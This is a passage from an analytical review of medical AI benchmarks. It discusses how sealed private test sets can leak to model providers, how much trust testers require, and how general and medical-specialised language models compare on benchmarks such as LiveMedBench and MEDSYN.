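In a sealed test, the questions stay private. An organisation writes them or takes them from unpublished records, and experts agree on the answers. The organisation fixes the questions, the scoring rules and the list of models before the first run, then tests the models and publishes the scores, perhaps with a few sample questions.

The risk that test questions will leak depends on where the model runs. If its weights are public, testers can run it on their own computers without sending the questions to anyone else. A closed model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider receives every question. A contract can forbid the provider to store the questions or use them for training, but testers cannot easily check that it complies. A second test with the same questions is therefore less secure than the first, because the model may have been trained on them in the meantime.

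Readers also have to trust the people who hold the questions. Testers could choose questions that suit one product, show the questions to a favoured developer, or run the test several times and report only the best result. Even honest testers can make mistakes in the answer key, and outsiders cannot find those mistakes as they did in MedQA. The private notes behind Lang1's results and the NYU team's 100 unpublished queries both have this drawback.

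Testers can reduce how much trust a private test requires. Before the test, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that doesn't reveal the questions but would be different if anyone edited them. When they later release the file, anyone can confirm that it is the one they used. They can also retire and publish part of the test each year so that outsiders can inspect the questions and answers. An institution with no product of its own can run the models. These steps don't prove that nobody saw the questions in advance.

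### Which models do better on less familiar questions

Private material has produced mixed rankings. Frontier models led on the NYU queries, OpenEvidence led on questions from its own users, and Lang1 led on its hospital's records. On the benchmarks in this section, general models came first overall, but much of their lead seems to come from size and age:

| Benchmark | Leading general model | Medical model | General model of similar size |
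|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMedBench | GPT-5.2, 39.2% | MedGemma 27B, 5.9% | QwQ-32B, 13.5% |
| Lee and colleagues' rare cases | GPT-5.2, 56.0% | Llama 3-Med42-70B, 42.1% | Llama 3.3 70B, 44.9% |
| PersianMedQA, in English | GPT-4.1, 80.7% | Meditron3-8B, 50.0% | Dorna2-Llama-3.1-8B, 51.2% |
| MEDSYN, English cases | Claude Opus 4.5, 64.6% | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, 38.7% | Qwen3-VL 8B, 40.2% |

The medical models score 14 to 33 points below the leading models but only one to eight points below general models of similar size, so medical training gave them no advantage even over models of their own size.

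The LiveMedBench results do not quite support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that general models consistently outperform specialised ones. The medical model Baichuan-M3 scored 25.6%, well above Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%, although Baichuan-M3 has 235 billion weights and is far larger than most medical models. OpenAI models came first, but their scores may be somewhat inflated because the grader, GPT-4.1, is also an OpenAI model.

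The general models also ranked above the medical models on the rare-case benchmark. All six general models scored between 45% and 56%, and the three medical models scored between 37% and 42%. Llama 3.3 beat Med42, which has the same number of weights, by 2.8 points. That is about 18 questions, a gap that chance could explain. Med42 is also built on an older model, Llama 3.

Several features of that test favoured the general models, especially GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 helped write the questions and judged the answers, although physicians agreed with 93% of its judgements in a sample of 100. The medical models received extra instructions to keep their answers short and leave out their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. GPT-5.2 may also have seen many of the original case reports in training, because its training data run to August 2025. The Llama 3 models are older and could have seen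 fewer.

PersianMedQA provides little evidence about specialisation, because Meditron3-8B is much smaller than the leading models. On the original Persian questions, Meditron3-8B scored 38.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 83.1%. Dorna2 scored 34.9%, less than Meditron3-8B, although its developers had adapted it to Persian.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an apparent exception in *MEDSYN*. Their benchmark has 452 published cases, each combining several kinds of evidence, such as scans, blood tests and microscope images. The model chooses the final diagnosis from four options. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, three medical models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged 64.1%. The five proprietary general models averaged 60.0%, and open general models about ten times the size of the medical ones averaged 46.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning teaches models relationships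 specific to these fields, such as how the shape of a heart tracing reflects the heart's electrical activity.

Judging from the percentages, this group contained only 13 cases, so the lead over the proprietary models is about half a case. Two of the medical models and Claude Opus 4.5 each got ten right, and the third medical model got five. With eight groups of specialties to compare, one such result could easily be luck. The cases also come from journals published between 2015 and 2025, so the models' training data may include some of them.

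MEDSYN provides better evidence that medical training helps, because it compares medical models with their base model. On the 398 English cases, the medical models HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu scored 4.8 and 3.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model they were built from. The newer general model Qwen3-VL 8B scored higher than both.

MedGemma 27B has also come close to much larger models. In the HIV study by Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues, it was one of only three models that still reasoned well as the questions became more complex, and it ranked between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But most of the questions were reworded exam material, so the result does not rule out leakage.
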